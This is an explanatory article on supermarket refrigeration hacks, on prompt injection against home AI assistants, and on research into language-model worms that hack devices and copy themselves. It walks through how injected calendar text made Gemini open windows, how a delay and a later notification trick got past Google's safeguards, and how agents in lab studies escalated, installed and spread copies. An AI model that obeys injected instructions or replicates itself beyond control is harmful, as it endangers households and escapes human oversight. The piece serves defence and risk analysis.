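The attackers who hacked European supermarket fridges seem not to have needed a language model. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Paul Chichester of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying "this wasn't an AI attack". Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said there was no evidence of AI and that the techniques didn't require it. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*, however, notes that investigators had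 not said whether AI played any part. Either way, the systems had weaknesses that people have known how to exploit for years.

The refrigeration controllers date from when technicians adjusted them in the store. Shops later connected them to the internet so that staff could monitor temperatures and fix faults remotely. Many had a web page where anyone with the password could set the temperature, and some still used the factory password. Danfoss, which made many of them, said most of the affected controllers in France were old models that no longer received updates.

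ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* cites reports that attackers forced refrigeration equipment into a constant defrost cycle. Freezers normally warm up briefly at night to melt ice, so this was a normal function that ran for too long. The attackers started at the equivalent of the home controller in the oven example, so they didn't have to persuade a model or get past a list of exposed devices, and the equipment accepted their commands as genuine.

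Cox Media Group's *Hackers target freezers, cold storage in cyberattacks* (2026) cites a Le Monde report that the attackers lengthened the defrost cycle from one hour to eight so that no alarm would sound. The normal limit on defrosting was only a setting, which guards against a careless technician but not against someone who controls the software that stores it. Similarly, a maximum temperature in a Home Assistant script gives no protection against an attacker who has taken over Home Assistant.

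Temperature readings can fail in the same way. In August, the security company Claroty disclosed flaws in two common refrigeration controllers. Food & Drink Business reports that an attacker could use them to interfere with the cooling while the system continued to show normal temperatures. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would still give a true reading. The manufacturers, Danfoss and Copeland, released corrected firmware, but Danfoss's fix didn't cover the older models it had stopped supporting.

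ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C* argues in its title for a limit built into the equipment, whoever sends the command. Such a limit is easier to set for a freezer than for an oven, because no one wants a freezer at 50°C. A manufacturer could end the defrost cycle at a fixed temperature with a switch that the controller can't override. The 15 fires suggest that some units had no such switch or had one that acted too late.

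One physical protection worked at an Intermarché in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, but it flooded the stock room. Heat in the cold room set off the sprinklers, and a delivery driver found the flood at four in the morning, about five hours after the attack had probably begun. The sprinklers didn't depend on the refrigeration controller, so the attackers couldn't switch them off through it, but the sprinklers couldn't save the food.

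Some evidence also supports network separation. According to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*, the Swedish chain ICA had 23 affected stores in November, and a spokesperson told the news site Cybersecurity Dive that all of them had connected their equipment outside ICA's centrally managed network. This fits the idea that the managed network protected the other stores. The evidence would be stronger if ICA had also said how many stores outside the network were unaffected, or whether the stores inside it used the same controllers.

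The systems attacked in November were commercial, and 1news.az's *Cyber-attack on supermarket freezers raises alarm over connected devices* reports no evidence that the attackers targeted household appliances. A home controller that is reachable from the internet and has a weak password would have the same weakness on a smaller scale. In Athens, the attackers set a butcher's refrigeration unit to 150 °C. His staff noticed at the start of their shift, he disconnected the unit from the Wi-Fi, and the meat was unharmed.

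Larger companies couldn't always act so quickly. Sabcobel, which runs refrigeration systems for the Delhaize chain in Belgium, had been trying to protect its customers since the October attack, but the units needed physical modifications. The second wave reached Delhaize stores three weeks after the first.

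## Hidden instructions that make an assistant misuse devices

If a household assistant reads its owner's email and can also open the windows, a sentence in an attacker's email may be enough to make it open them. This is called prompt injection, and it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. Unlike the people who attacked the supermarket freezers, the attacker may not need to take over a controller.

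### Why a model confuses text with instructions

When an assistant summarises an email, the connecting program sends the model the standing instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and the email $d$ as one sequence of tokens. The chat template $T$ joins them, and a model with weights $\theta$ gives each possible reply $y$ a probability:

$$p_\theta(y \mid T(s, u, d))$$

Database software had a similar problem, but programmers can solve it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. An email the model reads goes through the same weights as the user's request, and any word in it can change the reply.

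The chat template marks where the user's message begins, and developers train models to give that message more weight, but no program enforces this learned tendency. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) compared two places for an injected instruction in robots run by language models. A simple instruction scored 0.20 on the paper's scale when it arrived in the robot's observations and 0.50 in the task description, so the model partly distinguished between the two places. The scores for more sophisticated instructions didn't differ in this way.

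Developers can't just train a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because owners sometimes want it to follow one, as in "set the oven the way this recipe says". *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that models which did better at their assigned tasks also tended to obey more injected instructions.

Signatures and patches don't help much either, because the attacker's text arrives as ordinary input after the software has been verified and updated. This can happen even in a household with a correctly signed model, the newest runtime and up-to-date firmware.

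### A calendar invitation that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) gave the best-known demonstration on household devices in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, all of which used Gemini models running in Google's cloud rather than on the user's phone. The researchers used only their own accounts and devices.

The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, including deleting calendar events, stealing the subjects of emails and starting a Zoom call that filmed the user. Not all of them were new experiments. For disinformation, the researchers relied on someone else's earlier demonstration, and they described a self-spreading worm as a possible extension of the email theft. Three scenarios involved household devices, and all three went through the mobile app:

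1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. This requires only the victim's email address.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. Gemini's calendar agent, the component that reads the calendar, returns the titles, and the attacker's text becomes part of the conversation.
4. Gemini answers, and the devices do nothing yet.
5. The victim replies with an ordinary word such as "thanks". Gemini then calls Google Home, which opens the windows, starts the boiler or turns on the lights.

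The delay in the last step got around one of Google's safeguards. Google had prevented Gemini's agents from starting one another, so the calendar agent couldn't call the Google Home agent. But the calendar agent's output went back to the main model, which could call any agent. The attacker's text included an instruction for the main model to wait for the user's next message, by which time the calendar task was over. The delay also makes the attack harder to notice, because the window opens after a polite reply rather than while Gemini is reading the calendar.

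Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations automatically only from senders they know. This blocks invitations from many strangers but not from a colleague or a former friend.

### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a risk method from the car industry. They scored how easy each attack was from 0 to 3 on six factors: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user interaction. By the paper's criteria, the device attacks get

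$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". They then combined this with the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy.

| Outcome | Worst harm | Risk | Estimated risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the windows | Critical, for privacy | Critical | Medium |
| Filming the user through Zoom | Critical, for privacy | Critical | Medium |
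| Turning on the boiler | Moderate, for safety | High | Low |
| Turning on the lights | Moderate, for safety | High | Low |
| Deleting a calendar event | Minor, for daily life | Medium | Very low |

The windows got the top rating because someone could photograph the resident through them, while the risk of burglary scored one level lower. The abstract puts the share of threats rated high to critical at 73%, but the text lists 10 of 14 threats, which is 71%.

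The last column is an estimate, since the researchers did not test those defences. They assumed that, with the defences in place, an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. This lowers the average score to 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for a "moderately likely" attack.

### Google's fixes and the attack that got past them

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that the paper reproduces, Google said Gemini now asked for confirmation before more kinds of risky action, including device control. Google also said it had improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier, a model that looks for malicious instructions in emails and other content and filters them out. It said it had then tested the changes with the researchers' prompts and many variations. Google called the scenarios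 "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on real devices.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes these defences in more detail, along with reminders to the model to stay on the user's task, but gives no success rates.

Yair got past the new defences in 2026. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), the attacker's text could arrive in a notification from WhatsApp, Slack or SMS. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* explains that what Gemini's security check evaluated differed from what the user perceived, so the check treated the user as having approved an action they had not knowingly approved. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google has since patched this too and that there is no evidence that anyone has used the technique outside research.

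### What carries over to a local assistant

The weakness comes from having untrusted text and device tools in the same conversation, so running the model at home doesn't remove it. A Home Assistant owner creates the same combination by giving a local model access to their email and control of the window motors. The basic voice setup is safer, mainly because its model reads little text written by strangers.

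The attack text probably wouldn't work on other assistants, because the researchers wrote it for Gemini's agents and tools. The delay wouldn't always be necessary either. Home Assistant's sample code allows up to ten rounds of tool calls per request, so a model could read a calendar and open a window before it finished answering.

Google can add a classifier for every user at once, but a local assistant has only the defences its owner installed. Attackers who know which open-weight model a household uses can also download it and practise on their own computer as often as they like. They can automate some of this work. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adapted two programs that search for effective attack text and tried them on two models with 4 billion weights and on GPT-5. The paper also cites evidence that attacks often fail to transfer between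 open models and the most capable closed ones. An unusual model and custom tool names may similarly protect a household from attacks written for others, but not from a targeted attack.

### Success rates on small models

Published attack success rates for small models range from zero to 90%, depending largely on the test. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested ten local models with 94 known attack prompts entered directly. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in industrial documents, such as product specifications, that the model had to process. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues mixed a second voice into the user's speech and recorded which simulated tools the model called in eight scenarios, including smart-home control.

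| Test | Models | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* | Four with 1 to 1.7 billion weights | 31–71% |
| *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* | Six with 3 to 7 billion weights | 0% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Three with 7 to 8 billion weights | 84–90% |
| Liu and colleagues | Four small audio models | 33–56% |

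The zeros may understate the risk because the prompts were already public on sites such as Reddit and GitHub, so developers may have trained against some of them. Even if the 94 prompts were a random sample of attacks, a model that obeyed 3% of such attacks would have about a 6% chance of passing them all. The test also didn't include instructions hidden in other material, which are the main danger for a home assistant.

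The document test is closer to that danger, although many of its attacks only falsified the model's output. Writing a false value in a report is easier than choosing a device and calling the right tool. Larger cloud models did better on the same test, with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attack. *PromptLocate* (2025) used GPT-4o for its tests on AgentDojo because small open-weight models did poorly on the ordinary tasks there. In the audio tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, 27%, but it completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of ordinary requests and had the highest attack success rate, 69%. An owner who replaces a weak local model with a better one may therefore make an attack more likely to work.

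The best models still fail sometimes. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 chats with Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who sent 100 different emails would have a 39% chance of at least one success:

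$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 0.39$$

### Voices, screens, sensors and device names

A home assistant can also pick up instructions that nobody meant for it. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed 17 short scenes, which included speech from a television, text on a screen and people talking to each other. In 14 scenes, the assistant should not act without asking, and in the other three it should act.

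Most setups acted wrongly in at most one of the 14 scenes. But only one of the nine setups, a combination of several models, carried out even one of the three necessary actions. None raised the alarm when someone really fell. A program that always refused would have been 82% accurate, and no setup beat that. There were too few scenes to give a reliable error rate for a home, but the results show why a test has to include genuine commands as well as attacks.

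Giving the vision model a transcript of the sound made it less safe, and it acted wrongly in 4 of the 14 scenes. This matters for Home Assistant because its speech-to-text program also gives the model a transcript, which doesn't show that the words came from a television. But the distorted and ultrasonic sounds in Liu and colleagues' tests would first have to get through the speech-to-text program, so the success rates from those tests don't apply directly to this setup.

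Nobody seems to have published a success rate for instructions hidden in device names or sensor messages in a home controller. The robot experiments come closest for sensors, because they put instructions in the robot's observations. Across the two places where instructions were inserted, the robot completed both the attacker's task and the real one in 12.5% of runs. In those runs, a user who checked only that the real task was done would not have noticed the attack.

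*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) is the nearest parallel for device names. It examines the names and descriptions of tools, which the model can't verify and generally accepts, so a misleading description can make it choose the wrong tool or send data to the attacker. Home Assistant includes the names of exposed devices in its prompts, so an instruction in a device's name would reach the model with every request. The attacker would first have to get such a name into the prompts, for example by selling a device that supplies its own name and hoping the owner exposes the device without renaming it.

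Many sensors and switches communicate through MQTT, a simple messaging system. An attacker who can write to the right MQTT channel can send commands to a device directly, without going through the model. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) warns that weak access control in MQTT becomes a safety problem when MQTT carries a model's commands to devices.

### Training the model to resist

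Developers can train a model on examples of attacks, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. Another approach, JATMO, fine-tunes a model for one task. In the tests in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed against every attack, while attacks succeeded about 4 to 10 times less often against JATMO models. The tests compared different models, so the training may not explain the whole gap. The JATMO models still failed against some unusual phrasings, other languages and text about code. A model trained for one task might summarise email well but would make a poor general assistant.

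A smaller change is to add optimised tokens to the prompt without changing the model's weights, much like the learned prefix described earlier. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) mentions one such method, DefensiveTokens, but argues that a model's outputs still need fixed checks before they reach a device.

Adding ordinary warnings to the standing instructions takes even less effort. Liu and colleagues tried two defences that add text to the prompt of one audio model. Both made attacks somewhat less successful, but filtering the sound itself worked better.

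### Filtering what the model reads

An input filter removes text that looks like an attack before the assistant's model reads it. A filter that is itself a language model has much the same difficulty recognizing attacks as the assistant does, because "open the window at eight" may be an attack in one email and a harmless note from a spouse in another.

Audio filters can use information beyond the words spoken. Liu and colleagues built one that separates overlapping voices, compares the speakers, and blocks the request if a second speaker seems to be giving a command. It reduced the success rate of one ultrasonic attack from 82% to 34%, and of another high-frequency attack from 71% to 2%.

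The filter wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of genuine requests in a street, a bus or a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking, which is probably closer to a family dinner. The filter is also less reliable against a recording or a good imitation of the user's voice.

### Withholding device tools after reading

The connecting program can take away the device tools once the model has read something a stranger could have written. If $A$ is the set of all tools and $D$ the set of device tools, the model may use

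$$A_{\text{allowed}} = \begin{cases} A & \text{if the conversation contains no untrusted text} \\ A \setminus D & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nassi and colleagues propose a similar rule for Gemini. It doesn't depend on recognising the attack, because it removes the window tool whatever the email contains. They did not measure how well the rule works, and there seem to be no published measurements for home assistants.

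The program has to withhold the device tools until it clears the untrusted text from the conversation. If it restored them with each new message from the user, the delayed calendar attack would still succeed, because Gemini opened the window only after the user's "thanks". The restriction also has to cover notes that the model saves for later, since an attacker could hide the instruction there. If device names count as untrusted, every conversation starts without device tools, so the program would need to use names that the owner has approved when it sends them to the model.

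The drawback is that some reasonable requests fail. If a user said "Read me today's events, then turn on the hall light," the light would stay off unless the program asked the user to make the second request separately.

### Fixing the plan before reading

Another way to keep that request working is to have the model write its plan before it sees any untrusted text. It uses only the user's words to list two steps, getting the events and then turning on the hall light. Ordinary code carries out those steps, so a calendar title can't add a third one that opens the window.

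Untrusted text can still affect the values in a plan. If the user asks for the heating temperature that the landlord recommended in an email, a fake email can supply a dangerous number, so the limits in the controller and the heater are still needed. A fixed plan also can't handle "do whatever the recipe says", because the model doesn't know the steps until it has read the recipe. As with withholding tools, there seem to be no measurements of this approach on home assistants.

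Nassi and colleagues suggest a related check in which the assistant runs the request once with the outside text and once without it and, if the resulting actions differ, asks the user. On a home computer, this could double the wait for an answer. It would also interrupt the user whenever the text was supposed to affect the action.

### Asking the user

A confirmation step can stop an attack that has already misled the model. Google relied partly on this in 2025, but Yair's second attack showed how it can fail when the user doesn't understand what they are approving. The program that asks should name the exact action and accept only a direct answer to its question, not a general "yes" or "thanks" elsewhere in the conversation.

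Zhang and colleagues' tests suggest that the program rather than the model should decide when to ask the user. A model with 7 billion weights asked the user in 82% to 100% of scenes, but it wasn't consistently cautious, since its decision changed in 16 of the 17 scenes when the researchers repeated the test.

### Which defences can arrive as a patch

| Defence | What the update contains | Who could supply it for a local assistant |
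|---|---|---|
| Training | New weights or an adapter | The model's developer, and whoever quantises the model |
| Defensive tokens | A small file of numbers, if the runtime supports it | The developer or a volunteer |
| Warnings in the standing instructions | A few sentences | The home controller project or the owner |
| Input filter | A program or a second model | The home controller project or another developer |
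| Withholding tools, fixed plans and confirmations | Program code | The developers of the program that connects the model to its tools |

The defences in the last row are probably the most practical for homes. Home Assistant could add them in a normal release, and they would work with an old model that nobody maintains. They would also be easier to test than new weights, because a programmer can check directly that the window tool is unavailable after the model reads an email.

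An owner who connects a separate AI app to Home Assistant would need a patch for that app too. The app may read an email without involving Home Assistant, which then receives only a request to open a window and has no access to what the model read.

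## Models that break into devices and copy themselves

If an attacker uses a language model as malware, withholding device tools from an assistant gives no protection, because the model breaks into cameras, TV boxes and servers directly. If the attack also leaves a working copy of the model on each machine, and those copies keep spreading without human help, the malware is a worm.

The WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, but it relied on one known flaw, so patched computers were safe from it. A worm built on a language model could examine each device and devise an attack to suit it, but some computer would have to store and run gigabytes of model weights. Three groups tested parts of this idea in 2026, all in laboratories and against easy targets.

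### What each stage requires

| Stage | What the model must do | What the hardware must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Find a device | Search a network and recognise what has answered | A network connection |
| Gain access | Identify a weakness and exploit it without errors | Very little |
| Transfer files | Copy or download the weights, the runtime and the agent program | Disk space and bandwidth, for anything from a few gigabytes to over 100 |
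| Start a model | Install a runtime that suits the device's chip and operating system | Enough memory for the weights |
| Repeat | Start the copy on the same task | Enough speed to finish before someone removes the copy |

The agent program, often called a harness, carries out the model's tool calls, as Home Assistant does for a household assistant.

If $p_i$ is the chance that stage $i$ succeeds once the earlier stages have, the chance of completing the whole cycle is

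$$p_1 \cdot p_2 \cdot p_3 \cdot p_4 \cdot p_5$$

A model that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time completes all five only 33% of the time. Early tests measured the stages separately. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks on obtaining computers, stealing weights, installing copies and keeping them running. They concluded that models at the time were not a credible threat but were improving quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access. It also warned that a model could pass every task and still fail to complete the whole sequence.

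### Palisade's copies on rented servers

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, gave an agent one prompt telling it to exploit a server, obtain the server's login details and install a complete model there. The server ran a web application with one planted flaw. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

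| Model | Whose weights it copied | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
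| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 |

The last number in each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of weights. Claude and GPT can't copy their own weights, because these stay on their developers' servers, so the 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 installs a different model.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times, and if those runs count as failures, its success rate is 7%. Refusals probably wouldn't delay a determined attacker for long, since anyone with the weights of an open model can train it not to refuse.

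Breaking in was usually easier than copying. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 30 of its 47 runs but produced only nine working copies. Opus 4.5 gained full control every time but failed to produce a working copy in 31 of 37 runs. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to agents reaching the limit on how much text they could handle and to transfers timing out. A better agent program might fix both problems without improving the model.

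They also let copies make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. Nobody intervened after the first prompt. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is typical. If each step succeeded a third of the time, independently of the others, only one chain in 27 would get through three steps. But a worm can try again. With five attempts at each step, it would get through that step 87% of the time, so a low success rate matters much less if nobody notices the failures.

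### How easy the targets were

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist who was not involved in the study, said such test environments are "like soft jelly in many cases". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* repeats this comment from The Guardian and also reports his view that even a medium level of monitoring could make the results look far less frightening.

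Air and colleagues acknowledge much of this. The servers had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated attempts and no intrusion detection. Each application also stored a login for the server itself, which real web applications rarely do. Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research covers break-ins. This is a reasonable defence of the copying results, but the agent also received the target's address, so the experiment did not test whether it could find a target itself. They think finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory.

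O'Reilly also objected that the weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, and that sending that much data to every new victim would be conspicuous on a company network. Experts made the same point in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, but such transfers are routine only in data centres, not in houses. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, sending 119 GB would take about 13 hours. Sending a 9-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight would take half an hour, so the objection is weaker for small models.

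### A worm on a network of 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a worm that had to find its own targets. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that stood in for a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness, such as an old software flaw, a bad setting or a default password. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The researchers withheld the model's name and other details that would help someone rebuild the worm.

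They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. Every run started with one agent on one machine, and no human intervened. On average, the worm:

- identified 31.3 vulnerabilities
- gained administrator access to 23.1 machines
- launched a copy of the agent on 20.4 machines

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this figure has the wrong denominator:

$$\frac{23.1}{31.3} = 73.8\% \qquad \frac{23.1}{33} = 70\%$$

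The first fraction compares the exploited machines with the vulnerabilities the worm identified, and the second compares them with the whole network. The paper's other percentage, the 61.8% of the network that the worm copied itself to, is correct.

Only 44% of the individual agents' exploitation attempts succeeded, and about two-thirds of the failures came from mistakes in the attack code. The worm still spread because when one copy failed to break into a machine, another would later try. It took about five days to reach half the network.

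An infected device did not have to run the model itself. Only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor, and agents on the rest sent their requests to a model on another machine, much as Home Assistant sends requests to a separate Ollama server. A camera with almost no memory could therefore be part of such a worm if it could run the agent program and another machine ran the model.

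The average of 20.4 counts copies of the agent, not copies of the weights. To run several experiments at once, Guan and colleagues had all the agents use a shared pool of graphics processors, so the main runs never tested whether the worm could install a model. In a separate test on machines with real graphics processors, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts. The agents also had ready-made tools for packaging and launching copies, and they copied themselves to 88% of the machines they had exploited. Without these tools, they kept making errors.

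The conditions favoured the worm. No machine ran antivirus software or anything else that would try to stop it, and every machine could reach every other. On a real network, the agents would have had to find the few vulnerable machines among many secure ones. But the researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so the experiment doesn't show how well a more careful attacker would evade monitoring.

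### Anthropic's fifteen TV boxes

Both of those studies depended on data-centre graphics processors, which few homes have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap household devices could replace them. Both work in the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes the experiments in detail.

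In one experiment, the team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion weights, Gemma4-26B-A4B, among them. Each box did part of the calculation for every token and passed the result on. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second. A job that needs 100,000 tokens would take

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.39} \approx 256{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 71 \text{ hours}$$

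This matches the lower end of Anthropic's estimate. At the speed of the TV boxes, Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to get a model running on a new device, and Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, would need 28 to 51 hours. Conventional malware can start within seconds if the device is the kind its author expected.

Another experiment tested whether a small model could set up a runtime on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of nine hardware types, which ranged from small developer boards to data-centre chips. Software for one chip often doesn't work on another, so this is the study's most impressive result for a small model, but it covers only one of the five stages.

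To test spreading, the team created eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud and put an agent on one of them. The others had a debugging port open with no password, so they were trivial to access. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, far too many for the emulated devices, so it ran on an outside server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on each device.

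None of the other open-weight models that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. They could ask a larger model for help but made no useful requests. Scripps News also reports that when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A worm might therefore improve as it spreads without any change to its weights.

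### Models that can replicate and models that fit

In Anthropic's tests, the model that could manage the whole cycle was too large for the devices, and the models that came closer to fitting couldn't manage it. A model with $N$ weights, stored at $b$ bits each, needs at least

$$\frac{N \cdot b}{8} \text{ bytes}$$

of memory. The boxes had 4 GB each, which Tom's Hardware calls generous for such cheap devices. At 4 bits per weight, the minimums are:

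| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Smallest possible number of 4 GB boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 2 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 13 GB | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 93 |

Real numbers would be higher because Android and the runtime also need memory. Anthropic used 15 boxes for Gemma.

Splitting a model also makes it fragile. If each box holds a different part and there are no spares, the model stops when any box does. If each box has a 5% chance of losing power or its connection during the 71 hours, the chance that all 15 stay online is $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%. Boxes in 15 different homes would also take longer to pass data to each other than the boxes in the experiment, which shared a local network.

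A worm's growth depends on how long its copies survive. If one attempt to infect a new device takes $\tau$ hours and succeeds with probability $p$, and a copy lasts $D$ hours before someone removes it, then each copy produces on average

$$R = \frac{p \cdot D}{\tau}$$

new ones. The worm spreads only if $R$ is greater than 1. With $\tau = 71$ and an assumed success rate of one half, a copy has to survive for about six days. In Palisade's tests, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so at the same success rate a copy would have to survive for only an hour or two.

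### What Kimwolf adds to the comparison

Anthropic compares its hypothetical worm with Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Kimwolf is good evidence that attackers can take over such boxes in large numbers, but it is not an example of a model copying itself.

Two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. Anthropic estimates that together the copies would do roughly the work of 40 H100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor. Tom's Hardware finds this unimpressive, and it is little computing power for such a large botnet, but it would cost the attacker nothing and no hosting company could switch it off.

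Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent work, even at the fastest setup time of 28 hours. This understates the danger because the copies would work at the same time. If each infected device infected one more every 28 hours, the total would pass two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. That estimate is too short because it assumes that every attempt works, nobody removes a copy and each device can run a model alone. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, and at three days per doubling the same growth would take about nine weeks.

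### Will the gap close by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models (those with up to 30 billion weights) will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They make a weaker claim about replication, which is a harder task, saying only that small replicators "may be possible soon after".

Palisade's results give the forecast some support. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs. Qwen3.6-27B is already below Anthropic's limit of 30 billion parameters and copied itself in a third of its runs. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that small models fail, because Palisade's model worked on powerful servers where standard software installs easily, and the experimenters started each new round in most runs. Guan and colleagues' worm suggests that a good agent program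 can also make up for a weak model, so the gap might close even if models stopped improving.

The basis of the forecast is less convincing. Anthropic extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for general ability. A small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still lose track of a long installation, since small models often do worse on long tasks than you would expect from their scores on short questions. Confirming the forecast would require a model with at most 30 billion weights to complete the eight-device test with no larger model directing it.

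Even then, the model would have matched GLM-5.2 only in a test with open ports. It would still need several TV boxes to run on and days to set up each copy. So the forecast is plausible for a simplified test by the end of the year, but much less plausible for a worm that spreads through ordinary homes. Faster runtimes or smaller capable models could make such a worm more practical, and neither seems unlikely over a few years.

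### The critics

Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, called the study interesting engineering but not evidence of worms spreading in the real world. Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), from a partisan outlet, quotes him and accuses Anthropic of stitching together separate experiments. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections, including that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

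These descriptions of the experiments are accurate, and they rule out any claim that a TV box has already hosted a self-replicating model, though Anthropic didn't make that claim. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report, states that the tests were simplified and that small models struggled to complete the sequence. The critics have a stronger case against the headline that replication may be "months away", because most readers will take this to mean replication in their homes.

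Others question Anthropic's motives. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) notes that the one open-weight model to complete the test was Chinese and that Anthropic has accused Z.ai of copying Claude's abilities. It argues that the study builds a case for restricting the release of open weights, which would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. According to the same article, Anthropic wants limits on chip exports to China and mandatory safety tests.

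Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and it chose which models to test and how to present the results, so readers have good reason to want someone else to repeat the experiments. But that interest doesn't explain why a university group and Palisade reached broadly similar conclusions months earlier. In Palisade's tests, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at breaking in and installing a copy. Shwartz Ziv's employer also competes with Anthropic, so both sides may have a motive. The open ports and the outside server are better reasons for doubt.

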